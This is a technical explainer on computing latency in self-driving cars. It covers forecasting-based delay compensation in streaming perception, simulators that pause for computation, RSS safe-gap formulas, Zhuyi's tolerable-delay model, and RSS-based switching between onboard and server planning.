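Forecasting improved the streaming score more than better timing did. The software linked boxes across successive results, estimated each object's movement with a Kalman filter, and predicted where the boxes would be at each query time. This took less than 2 ms. Forecasting also changed which detector was best, because it partly compensated for the extra delay of slower, more accurate detectors. Across 80 combinations of detector, image size and computing power, forecasting and better timing together improved the score by 4 to 80%, with an average of 33%.

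Adding processors gave only a limited improvement, because it raises throughput without shortening latency. In the 100 ms example, with three graphics cards taking turns, the results would be 133 ms old at every query instead of 133 to 200 ms old. In a simulation with unlimited cards, the best score rose from 17.8 to 20.3, about half of what the most accurate detector scored when processing time was ignored.

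A faster graphics card has a limited effect on a very slow detector. A newer card cut the 700 ms detector's runtime to 338 ms, but its streaming score rose only from 6.2 to 8.2. Delay from image preparation was easier to remove. Much detection software did this step on the main processor, where it could overlap with work on other frames. That didn't reduce throughput, but it still delayed each picture. Moving the step to the graphics card saved 21 ms per picture.

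### Training a detector to predict the next frame

A Kalman filter uses only the detected boxes, although the images also contain clues about movement. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) built the forecast into the detector. Their system, StreamYOLO, starts from a detector that takes about 18 ms per frame, well under the 33 ms between frames. Each result is therefore always scored against the next frame, so the network only has to predict one frame ahead.

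During training, the network received the previous and current frames, and its boxes were compared with the true positions in the next frame. In use, the network keeps its processed version of the previous frame in memory, so the extra input adds less than 1 ms. Predicting the next frame raised the streaming score from 31.2 to 34.2, and the complete method raised it by 4.9 points from the same baseline.

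Part of that gain came from giving fast-moving objects more weight in training. If an object's boxes in two successive pictures overlap by half, it gets twice the weight of a parked car. An object that first appears in the next picture gets only about 0.7 times the parked car's weight, a value Yang and colleagues chose by trial. The low weight makes sense because nothing in the earlier pictures shows where the object will be.

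The method depends on the detector finishing within one frame. A detector that takes 100 ms needs to forecast 133 to 200 ms ahead. An object at 30 m/s moves 4 to 6 m in that time, and a detector trained to forecast 33 ms ahead would correct for only 1 m of it. A detector that is normally fast enough has the same problem whenever a cycle runs late, which is most likely in heavy traffic.

### Forecasts that adapt to the delay

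Later methods forecast several moments and pick one forecast when the delay is known. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) describes one of these methods, Transtreaming, which selects the predicted frame that best matches the time when the result will be used.

*Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 3D positions and introduces a benchmark built from nuScenes, with six cameras and labels 12 times a second. An earlier 3D streaming benchmark, ASAP, tested detectors on single frames, but most newer camera-based detectors also use past frames. On a busy computer, those past frames are unevenly spaced in time, which can make a network trained at a fixed frame rate less accurate. The 2025 benchmark reproduces this uneven spacing by drawing the delay at random from timings measured on a real device.

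Peng and colleagues' own method, LASP, adjusts its memory of past frames for the actual time gaps between them and predicts a short path for every object. When the network finishes, the software checks how much time has passed and reads each object's position off its path. It keeps updating the positions this way until the next result is ready. By then, the data's age can be twice the network's computing time.

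They compared several corrections on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, where the network processed only about two frames a second. The score is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hold the last result | 0.304 |
| Train the network to predict one fixed time ahead | 0.314 |
| Extrapolate at constant velocity | 0.331 |
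| Speed up the network to 3.4 frames a second | 0.334 |
| LASP | 0.353 |

Constant-velocity extrapolation takes only a few multiplications per object, but it improved the score nearly as much as making the network more than 50% faster. It also beat the network trained to predict a fixed time ahead, presumably because the real delay varied. With delay, LASP scored about 80% of what it scored without delay, a far smaller loss than in the 2020 experiment. The two tests differ, though. The car's own movement shifts everything in a camera image, while in 3D the software can subtract that movement. The nuScenes scoring is also more lenient, since its loosest setting accepts a detection up to 4 m from the object's true centre.

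Work in 2026 extended the approach to other sensors and to planning. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras that directly predicts where objects will be when its output becomes available. Malvezzi and colleagues built delay compensation into the tracker of their race car. Cars in its series reach 80 m/s, at which speed they travel 8 m in 100 ms.

*SWIFT* uses a large network that updates its summary of the scene once a second and takes up to 0.94 seconds to do so. A small network plans from this summary and current camera images. The summary can be almost two seconds old, so the large network trains to anticipate the scene over a fixed span, which has to satisfy

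prediction span ≥ time between updates + computing time of an update

Here that is 1.0 + 0.94 = 1.94 seconds, and the developers chose 2 seconds. In a test on recorded drives, cutting the span to 1 second lowered the score by 0.8 to 1.7 points out of 100. Extending it to 4 seconds lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so predicting further ahead than the delay requires can also make the results worse.

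### Correcting the plan as well as the picture

A planned route also goes out of date. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s and turning left at 10 degrees per second, and its route is based on a picture taken 200 ms ago. Since then the car has moved 2.8 m and turned 2 degrees. A point on the route that was 30 m straight ahead is now 27.2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. If the software keeps using the old coordinates, the car will steer towards a point about 1 m off the route.

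The software can correct this by subtracting the car's movement from every point on the route and rotating the result by the change in heading. This is the most reliable form of delay compensation because the car measures its own movement and doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions.

Planning should also start from the state expected when the command takes effect, as with the car braking for a rock. Suppose the data is 150 ms old when planning begins, planning takes 100 ms and the brakes need 20 ms to respond. The software then has to predict other road users' positions 270 ms ahead of the data. It also has to predict the ego vehicle's position 120 ms ahead, using the commands it has already sent. At 14 m/s, the vehicle travels another 1.7 m in that time. The turn that the software rejected in the *DrivingBench* trial shows what can go wrong when a path starts from an outdated state.

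Streaming accuracy can account for planning time. Li, Wang and Ramanan suggest that the benchmark require, at time t, an estimate of the state at t + η, where η (eta) is the time planning takes. A perception system would then get credit only for a forecast that is right when the plan is ready.

### Running control faster than perception

The car's speed and heading update far more often than its world model, so the controller can keep correcting the steering while perception is still processing. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with a system called DIVA in the CARLA driving simulator.

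DIVA's main network turns camera and lidar data into a route and a target speed. A small control network converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands 20 times a second. When no new perception result is available, the software shifts the stored route to the car's current position and heading and runs only the control network. This takes 3.8 ms, compared with about 19 ms for a full cycle. The control network also receives the time since the last perception update. In 30% of training examples, the researchers delayed the perception data by 250 or 500 ms so that the network would learn to handle old data.

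They then tested lower perception rates on 52 difficult routes, with perception latency set to 0.1 seconds. When control still ran 20 times a second, the driving score barely changed as the perception rate fell, and the car's distance from the centre of its lane grew only slowly. When the same network held each command until the next perception result, the score collapsed at a perception rate of 5 times a second.

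At that rate, the car holds each command until the data behind it is 100 to 300 ms old. Perception is equally late in both versions, so the difference comes from how the car responds to its own movement. At 14 m/s, a car that holds its steering for 200 ms travels 2.8 m without correcting any error. A conventional controller also stayed close to its normal score when it ran 20 times a second on the shifted route, so frequent correction seems to matter more than the learned control network.

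The experiment is good evidence that a car can follow a route with infrequent perception, but much weaker evidence about sudden hazards, because only 4 of the 52 routes were emergency-braking routes. The rest were lateral manoeuvres, turns at junctions, and merging or highway driving. If a pedestrian steps out just after a frame is captured at 5 Hz, the next frame comes up to 200 ms later, and the 100 ms of latency adds to that delay, however often the control network runs.

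In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave the small, fast network new camera images. A large model updated its summary of the scene five times a second, and the small network combined that summary with the current image at every 50 ms step. Some other driving systems based on language models instead run the model on every second simulation step and repeat the old command in between. Training the small network on summaries of random age cut the average error in its planned positions from 3.7 to 3.1 cm.

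They ran the same small network with a fresh command either at every step or at every second step. With a fresh command at every step, the car completed 94% of its routes instead of 82%, and red-light violations fell from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The overall driving score did not improve by more than the variation between runs, partly because a car that gets further also meets more traffic. Neither version was close to safe, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of fresh commands than of how a competent car would drive.

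### Where prediction fails

Forecasting works for vehicles that keep moving as they were. If a pedestrian walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s stops, a forecast 300 ms ahead will place them about 40 cm too far forward. If a standing pedestrian starts to walk, the forecast will still place them on the kerb. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s who swerves by 30 degrees will be about 75 cm to one side of the forecast position after the same 300 ms.

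These errors are modest, in line with the bounds for short delays. The larger problem is that the car can't respond to a change until a sensor has recorded it and the software has processed the data. Compensation makes old information more accurate, but even perfect extrapolation doesn't shorten the car's reaction time when another driver suddenly brakes. An object that has only just become visible has no earlier position to extrapolate from.

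*SWIFT* measures how much current images matter in such cases by testing its system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, with and without current images for the planning network. Without them, the success rate fell from 88% to 62% in emergency-braking scenarios and from 60% to 40% in scenarios that required giving way. The test probably exaggerates the loss, because the network was trained with current images and not retrained without them.

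The developers' earlier test with older scene information, which used real Waymo recordings, supports the same conclusion. Fresh images raised the average rating of the fine-tuned version's plans by 0.42 points in scenes where another vehicle cut in, on a scale where typical plans scored about 8. They made no difference around construction sites, where little changes from one moment to the next. The test included only 20 cut-ins and 15 construction scenes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is what one would expect if prediction fails mainly when someone does something new.

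### What an average score hides

Suppose 2% of the objects in a benchmark are braking hard, swerving or newly visible. A forecasting method correctly predicts 95% of the ordinary objects and 20% of the sudden ones, so its average accuracy is 93.5%. If engineers triple its success on the sudden cases, to 60%, the average rises by only 0.8 points. They could raise it slightly more by correctly predicting one more ordinary object in every hundred. A team trying to improve the average therefore has little reason to work on the cases most likely to cause a crash.

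Streaming scores give a parked car the same weight as a car that is cutting in, and they penalise a 20 cm error in a pedestrian's box even when it makes no difference to braking. StreamYOLO gives new objects less weight during training, which is a sensible way to raise such a score but may not train a car well to notice a child who runs into the road.

Benchmarks often break the score down by object size. In the 2020 experiment, with forecasting and unlimited graphics cards, the streaming score for large objects was 60% of the most accurate detector's ordinary score, but for small objects it was only 24%. Small objects in an image include distant vehicles, which a fast car needs to detect early.

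A similar breakdown by event would be more useful for judging delay. Researchers could report separately how long a system takes to register a new object, the start of braking or a change of direction. Li, Wang and Ramanan mention an earlier metric, the number of frames a detector needs to find an object after it appears. It doesn't include computing time, but a version in milliseconds under streaming conditions would measure the delay for new objects, which the average hides.

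### Simulators that wait for the computer

Tests of whole driving systems often ignore computing time, as ordinary detection benchmarks do. In the standard Bench2Drive test, the simulator pauses all traffic while the driving software computes its next command, so a two-second delay doesn't lower the system's score.

The developers of *SWIFT* measured what the pause is worth by letting traffic continue for a set time before each command took effect.

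| Delay before a command takes effect | Driving score out of 100 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard test) | 80.3 | 56% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 1% |

SWIFT takes about 110 ms per decision, so roughly 75 is a fairer score for it than 80. The pause inflates the scores of slower systems much more. One competitor in the same comparison scored 79.3 in the standard test but took 2.5 seconds per decision. It would probably drive much worse than SWIFT in moving traffic, though its score without the pause is unknown. Some systems may also tolerate delay better than others, and one that plans from the expected state might lose less than SWIFT did.

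*DriveWLA* (2026) reports results from running the same driving network through 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds realistic scenes from real recordings. The simulator first paused for each decision, which took about 1.7 seconds, and then ran continuously. Without the pause, the overall score fell from 41.5 to 29.4 out of 100. In the scenarios rated hard, it fell by more than half, from 31.4 to 14.5.

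The collision part of that score improved from 65.8 to 73.3, even though the car completed less of its routes and drove less smoothly. This is probably because it covered less ground and so met fewer hazards. Someone who looked only at the collision score could conclude that a delay of 1.7 seconds makes a car safer.

Running the simulator continuously probably made the network look worse than it was, whereas pausing it had made the network look better. The network needed about 0.97 seconds per decision. Most of the remaining time went on preparing the images and drawing the simulated scene, and a real car doesn't have to draw the scene.

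A more repeatable solution keeps the pauses but adds a realistic delay to each command. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses fixed delays of 50 to 200 ms in CARLA. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) measures the computing time, converts it to simulation steps, and has the car repeat its old command for that many steps. With 50 ms steps, a 60 ms computation would count as 100 ms, so shorter steps make the test more accurate.

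A fixed delay leaves out the slow cycles. Li, Wang and Ramanan included them by drawing each computing time at random from recorded ones. For one detector, this gave a simulated streaming score of 12.652, compared with 12.645 on the real hardware, so the method can be very accurate. However, they drew the computing times independently, and on the road slow cycles tend to come in groups when traffic is heavy. Replaying whole stretches of recorded timings would preserve those groups.

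The timings also need to cover the whole path from sensor to command. Huang and colleagues tested a network called DriveVA on their full-size vehicle. It met their 1.2-second limit when they timed only the network, but exceeded it once they included the steps before and after. The software also took a new frame only every half second and started each plan on a frame captured after the previous plan was finished, so almost all plans were 1.5 seconds apart. They conclude that a network's computing time can rule it out but can't show that it is fast enough.

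A real car can imitate the pause by stopping while the model chooses its next command. In *DrivingBench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable drove in this stop-and-go pattern, taking a median of 22 seconds between its previous action and a new driving command, compared with 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The stops made turns harder because the Corolla's power steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling. From a standstill, the steering took a median of 4 seconds to complete 90% of a change, about twice as long as when the car was already moving.

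## How much delay a traffic situation allows

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car keeps its speed until the brakes act and then slows to a stop, so the distance it needs has two parts:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car is travelling at 14 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the road 20 m ahead. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 12.25 m while braking to a stop. The remaining 7.75 m allows a response time of about 550 ms. This has to cover everything between the pedestrian's step and the start of braking, including the wait for a sensor frame, computing, confirmation of the detection and the brakes' own delay.

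| Distance to the pedestrian | Longest response time at 14 m/s | Longest response time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 200 ms | Too close to stop |
| 20 m | 550 ms | Too close to stop |
| 30 m | 1,270 ms | 250 ms |
| 40 m | 1,980 ms | 750 ms |

A faster computer can prevent the car from hitting the pedestrian only within a fairly narrow range of distances. If the pedestrian is closer than that, the car can't stop in time, but a shorter delay still makes the impact less severe. A car travelling at 14 m/s, 10 m from the pedestrian, would hit them at 6 m/s with no delay and at about 10 m/s with a delay of 300 ms.

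Yu and colleagues apply the same formula to their low-speed shuttles. A shuttle moving at 5.6 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 4 m to stop. With the average computing latency of 164 ms, plus 20 ms for the vehicle's network and mechanical parts, it can avoid objects at least 5 m away. In the slowest cycles, which take 740 ms, the object has to be at least 8.3 m away.

The radar and sonar can also stop the shuttle without going through the main computer, which protects against slow cycles and missed objects. This takes as little as 30 ms and reduces the distance to 4.1 m. The main computer still controls the shuttle more than 90% of the time. All these distances start from when the object is sensed, so waiting 100 ms for the next frame would add 0.6 m.

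### A safe distance to the car in front

A car in front keeps moving while it brakes, so a self-driving car behind it doesn't need a gap as long as its own full stopping distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a formula for the gap it does need. The formula is part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, although other drivers can always run into it.

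Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains the rule and its proof step by step. With simpler symbols, it is

minimum gap = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

- v is the speed of the ego vehicle, and u is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the longest time the ego vehicle might take to start braking after the car in front does.
- a is the ego vehicle's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
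- b is the deceleration that the ego vehicle then applies. Hasuo sets it at the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
- B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it reaches as a result. The formula then subtracts the last term, the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

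The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. Hasuo shows that this is enough when the ego vehicle brakes more gently than the car in front, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to show that cars obeying the rule don't collide, provided its assumptions hold.

Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 m/s² and 8 m/s² for braking by the ego vehicle and the front car, respectively. The table uses these values for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and adds a longer response time for comparison.

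| Part of the formula | Response time 300 ms | Response time 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed | 7.50 m | 12.50 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.09 m | 0.25 m |
| Ego vehicle's braking distance | 81.92 m | 84.50 m |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | −39.06 m | −39.06 m |
| Minimum gap | 50.45 m | 58.19 m |

The extra 200 ms adds 7.74 m to the minimum gap, or about 3.9 m per 100 ms. At 25 m/s, the car travels only 2.5 m in 100 ms. The rest comes from the assumption that the car accelerates during the response time. In another 100 ms it gains 0.2 m/s, which adds about 1.3 m to its braking distance. Accelerating also carries it about 8 cm further during the response time. If engineers could guarantee that the car never accelerates when it is near the minimum gap, each 100 ms of delay would add only 2.5 m.

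Engineers can also solve the formula for the response time that a given gap allows. With these values, a gap of 45 m allows about 160 ms, and a gap of 60 m allows about 550 ms. A gap under 39 m breaks the rule even if the car responds instantly.

Liu and colleagues used RSS distances to check whether their faster versions of Apollo and Autoware also drove more safely when no crash occurred. In simulation, their changes cut the number of times the car came too close to other vehicles by 73% in Apollo and 47% in Autoware.

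### Disputes over the assumed values

Other values in the RSS formula can affect the minimum gap more than the response time does. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum gap in the example grows by 7.8 m, about as much as from an extra 200 ms of delay. If a wet road limits the ego vehicle's braking to 3 m/s² instead of 4, the gap grows by 27 m, about as much as from an extra 700 ms.

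*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines why these values are hard to know. Grip depends on the tyres as well as the road. A downhill slope makes braking weaker, and in a curve the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. The ego vehicle's brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. The car in front may have better tyres or brakes than its model normally has, and although most cars can't brake harder than about 10 m/s², some may be able to. Conditions can also change halfway through a stop, for example when a car slides from dry road onto ice.

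Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car in front travels at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration during that time, the formula gives a minimum gap of 21.25 m. But the formula compares only where the two cars would stop, and with this gap they would collide earlier, while both were still moving. The ego vehicle needs a gap of 23.5 m to avoid the collision. For such cases, they add a second calculation and use the larger result. Hasuo's proof excludes these cases by assuming that the front car brakes harder.

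*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues against handling uncertain values by assuming the worst that is physically possible. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, and had also co-written the critique. A car that allowed for the best brakes on any road in the world would always leave enough room for a racing car to stop in front of it, which would be safe but would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. RSS therefore assumes only "reasonable and foreseeable" behaviour, with values that can differ between countries. If another driver brakes harder than expected, a separate RSS rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash some other way if it can do so without causing another. That may be impossible with cars on both sides.

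Koopman and colleagues agree that using one worst case for all conditions is impractical, since the safe gap is far longer on an icy hill than on a dry, level road. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow sets, each with its own strict limits. Engineers can then prove that the car is safe within each set, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which set it is in.

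Another simplification is that the brakes reach full force immediately. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the guarantees of RSS to other braking profiles.

These replies make RSS practical, but they also make its delay limits partly a matter of policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that regulators would have to help set the values RSS uses. An engineer who calculates that a 300 ms delay is acceptable has relied on someone's judgement about how hard the car in front is likely to brake.

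### Zhuyi's search for the longest tolerable delay

RSS starts from a response time and gives a distance. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, start from the positions of the road users and look for the longest delay that still avoids a collision. Their model, developed at Harvard University and NVIDIA, does this separately for each road user:

1. It assumes that processing a frame takes one second.
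2. It adds time for confirming the road user over several frames.
3. It calculates how far the ego vehicle travels in that time at its current acceleration, and then under hard braking of at least 4.9 m/s².
4. It looks for a future moment when the ego vehicle has used no more than 90% of the distance to the road user's predicted position and is moving at no more than 90% of the road user's speed.
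5. If there is no such moment, it shortens the processing time by 33 ms and tries again, down to a minimum of 33 ms.

The first processing time that passes is the longest tolerable one for that road user. If the software predicts several possible paths, it can use a cautious percentile of the results instead of the average.

The allowance for confirmation has a large effect. Zhuyi calculates it as

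confirmation time = 5 × (processing time being tested − current processing time)

where 5 is the number of frames the software needs. Suppose the car currently takes 33 ms per frame and the model tests 167 ms. The confirmation time is 5 × 133, or 667 ms, and the total reaction time is 833 ms. A limit of 167 ms on processing can therefore correspond to a reaction time five times as long. The formula counts only the extra confirmation time compared with the current setting, so it adds nothing if the processing time stays the same. That seems reasonable for an object the car is already tracking but too optimistic for a new one.

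The car must process each camera's images often enough for the road user in view that allows the least delay. If that delay is 167 ms, the car must process the images six times a second.

Hsiao and colleagues tested the Zhuyi model with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. They ran each scenario at a range of frame rates to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision, then compared it with the model's estimates. In the cut-out scenarios, the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle, while vehicles on both sides prevent the ego vehicle from steering round it. The last column gives the total rate required for the front camera and two side cameras at the busiest moment, as a share of the 90 frames a second that all three would normally process.

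| Scenario | Ego speed | Lowest rate without a collision (frames per second) | Zhuyi's highest estimate (frames per second) | Share of frames needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | 9 m/s | 2 | 7 | 12% |
| Fast cut-out | 18 m/s | 6 | 11.7 | 36% |
| Cut-in | 31 m/s | Below 1 | 7.3 | 12% |
| Close cut-in | 27 m/s | 3 | 6.9 | 10% |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 18 m/s | 3 | 7.1 | 12% |
| Car ahead brakes to a stop | 31 m/s | Below 1 | 8 | 36% |
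| Front and right activity, version 1 | 18 m/s | Below 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Front and right activity, version 2 | 18 m/s | Below 1 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Front and right activity, version 3 | 27 m/s | Below 1 | 6.6 | 11% |

Zhuyi's estimates were always above the lowest safe frame rate. Speed alone was a poor guide to the tolerable delay. The fast cut-out at 18 m/s needed at least six frames a second, while an ordinary cut-in at 31 m/s needed fewer than one.

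In the scenario where the car ahead brakes to a stop, the ego vehicle follows 50 m behind it. If both cars start at 31 m/s, RSS with the earlier values would require about 75 m, so the situation would count as dangerous under RSS before either car braked. Yet the simulated car avoided a crash while processing one frame per second. RSS assumes that the ego vehicle brakes half as hard as the car in front, which was evidently not the case here.

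Hsiao and colleagues conclude that 36% or fewer of the frames are enough for safety in these scenarios. They calculated this share from the estimates for each camera because their test system could not run the cameras at different rates. The collision tests still support the broader point that the car doesn't need every frame, since it avoided a crash in every scenario at six frames a second, 20% of the usual number.

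They also calculated the required rate for many combinations of speeds. With 100 m to spare, five frames a second were always enough. With only 30 m, only a few combinations needed 15 frames a second or more, and in many others with high speeds, no rate could prevent the collision. As in the pedestrian example, avoiding a collision depends on very fast processing in only a small range of situations.

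Zhuyi converts delay to a frame rate by assuming that the computer finishes one frame before it starts the next. A pipelined computer works on several frames at once, so a check of its frame rate alone would miss a long delay.

The model also depends on correct detection and prediction. The estimates in the table come from the simulator's record of where every vehicle was and where it went next. When Hsiao and colleagues ran Zhuyi on what the car itself perceived and predicted, the estimates varied, mostly because of the predictions. The model also sets no limit for a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, such as one behind a van. If the software slows a side camera because nothing seems to be happening there, it will take longer to detect any change. Hsiao and colleagues leave detection errors, hidden areas and undetected objects to future work.

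### Adding delay until the car crashes

Researchers can also find the limit by experiment. Liu and colleagues delayed the control command in simulation by increasing amounts until the car crashed. They tested four situations:

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Longest latency without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that suddenly slows | 20 km/h | 10 m | 621.8 ms |
| Following a car that suddenly slows | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411.2 ms |
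| Another vehicle cuts in closely | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 235.5 ms |
| A road user emerges from behind an obstruction | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 159.5 ms |

The original Apollo's average latency of 74 ms is well below all four limits, but its worst case of 203 ms exceeds the last one, which is a reason to judge a driving computer by its slowest cycles. The modified version's worst case of 124 ms is within all four limits.

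With braking at 8 m/s², the stopping formula allows a response time of about 130 ms for the last row, which roughly agrees with the simulation. For the first row, it allows more than 1.4 seconds even if the car ahead stops instantly, over twice the limit in the simulation. The simulated car may have braked more gently, or it may have needed several frames to detect that the car ahead was slowing. The formula leaves out such weaknesses in the software, which affect limits found by experiment.

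In May 2026, Weng and Yun reported a sharper limit in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*. In the CARLA simulator, a single neural network controlled a car's steering, throttle and brakes using one camera and the car's speed, without a separate planner or controller. The researchers tested several versions of the network with added delays of up to 200 ms, and ran each setting 12 times on four urban routes with different amounts of traffic.

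With delays of up to 100 ms, 0 to 25% of the runs included a collision, depending on the version, and at least 11 of the 12 runs reached the end of the route. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and the researchers describe a "cliff" around that delay. At 200 ms, 83 to 100% of the runs included a collision, and at most one in 12 reached the end.

This figure may not apply to other cars, for several reasons. At delays of 100 ms or more, the researchers lengthened the interval between commands along with the delay. At the 200 ms setting, a command took effect about 200 ms after the image it was based on and stayed in force for another 200 ms, so the car was acting on data up to 400 ms old. The DIVA experiment, which separated the control rate from the perception rate, showed that holding commands is harmful in itself. The network also didn't correct for delay. The study doesn't report the car's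 model or its speeds, so the delays can't be converted into distances.

The tolerable delay varied even within this study. When one version of the network always processed full-size images, with a delay of 150 ms, 58% of its runs included a collision. When it used full-size images only near traffic lights and smaller images, with a delay of 100 ms, elsewhere, none of its 12 runs included a collision. Twelve runs are too few for exact percentages, but the difference is large.

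Other systems drive with much longer delays. Sony Honda's computer averages 296 ms from exposure to plan, and GPT-6 Astra steered a Corolla round a course of cones at walking pace with delays of several seconds. How much delay a car can tolerate depends on its speed, its distance to other road users, its control rate and how it corrects for delay. The experiment is good evidence that a system can fail abruptly once its delay passes some limit, so engineers need to find that limit for their own car.

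### When a server does part of the computing

A car can send some of its computing to a server by radio, which saves energy but makes the response slower and less predictable. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, June 2026) uses RSS to decide when a traffic situation allows the extra delay. In this Ulm University study, a server plans the car's trajectory while the car keeps its own planner in reserve.

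The measured response time was 319 ms with the car's planner and 450 ms with the server's. Switching back to the car's planner takes another 54 ms if the software has prepared for it. The method compares the RSS distance for these times with the actual gap and assigns the situation one of three states. The distances below assume both cars travel at 25 m/s and use the earlier RSS values.

| State | Condition | Gap in the example | What the car does |
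|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The gap is long enough for a 450 ms response | More than 56.2 m | Uses the server |
| Guarded | The gap is too short for 450 ms but long enough for 319 + 54 = 373 ms | 53.3 to 56.2 m | Keeps using the server but prepares its own planner |
| Dangerous | The gap is too short even for 373 ms | Less than 53.3 m | Switches to its own planner and brakes |

In the guarded state, the car's planner runs at a low rate, with its settings already adjusted for braking. This preparation cut the time to switch back from 96 ms to 54 ms. In simulation, the guarded state lasted an average of 15.5 time steps before the situation became dangerous, long enough to prepare.

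The researchers also made eight test drives on public roads in Ulm. The guarded state gave the car time to prepare before six switches, and seven times the situation became safe again without a switch. But four times the situation went straight from safe to dangerous. A car that cuts in closely can cross a guarded zone only 3 m wide almost instantly.

To measure response times, Dehler and colleagues made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed how long the car took to react. This includes waiting time, which measuring computing time alone would miss. They ran the test 500 times for each planner and used the 99th percentile, so only about five runs were slower. The simulator supplied finished detections, so the times exclude delays from real sensors and detection software. For the road tests, they raised the values to account for both. They also added an artificial 300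 ms to make critical situations easier to create. Without it, the response times were 489 ms with the car's own planner and 570 ms with the server's.

Dehler and colleagues argue that the 99th percentile of delay is sufficient. At ten cycles a second, the delay exceeds this value about once every ten seconds on average, but the next cycle begins 100 ms later and will very likely be normal.

One slow cycle can still use up some of the safety margin. If the first frame showing a hazard is slow and the next one takes the normal time, the car responds up to 100 ms late. At 25 m/s, a 100 ms delay makes the safe distance under RSS about 3.9 m longer than the distance calculated from the chosen response time. The delay is longer if the computer can't start the next frame until it has finished the slow one.

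The argument is weaker still if slow cycles come in groups. If 1% of all cycles are slow and all of them happen in dense traffic, which makes up 5% of driving time, then one in five cycles in dense traffic is slow. Even if the slow cycles are spread randomly within dense traffic, three in a row will occur there about once every 12 seconds. If they were spread randomly over all driving, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours.

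Road data suggest that the grouping of long delays is a real concern. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 200 hours of recorded driving by Pony.ai test cars. The longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and in near-accidents. In several emergencies, the car had to brake hard because lidar processing was late, including one in which an SUV was crossing a junction that the car was about to enter. Apollo also ran more slowly in heavy traffic in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

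Dehler and colleagues mention that traffic increases delay, but each of their 500 runs records a single reaction, so the data can't show whether one slow cycle tends to follow another. A stronger test would record long sequences of cycles in dense traffic and take the 99th percentile from those alone. Until someone does this, 319 and 450 ms are reasonable values for an experiment but not safe upper limits for a car on the road.

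### Comparison with human drivers

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid certain collisions. The requirement is based on the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or course. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns the requirement into a simple model of a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². By the stopping formula, this car needs a time to collision of at least 1.2 seconds when closing on another vehicle at 10 m/s. A driver who took one second to respond and braked equally hard would need 1.8 seconds. If a vehicle cut in at that closing speed with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the model car would avoid it but the driver would not.

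The study also uses a model of a careful human driver, who first lifts a foot from the accelerator, slowing the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes. The deceleration rises steadily to 7.59 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. This gradual build-up adds about as much stopping distance as waiting another 0.3 seconds and then braking at full force. Comparing only the times at which braking starts would miss this added distance.

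Comparing a human response time with a computer's latency is harder because the two start from different moments. A human response time usually starts with an event on the road, such as the car ahead beginning to brake, and includes the time the driver takes to notice the event, understand it and move a foot to the brake. A computer's latency usually starts when the sensor captures the data, and it leaves out the confirmation delay.

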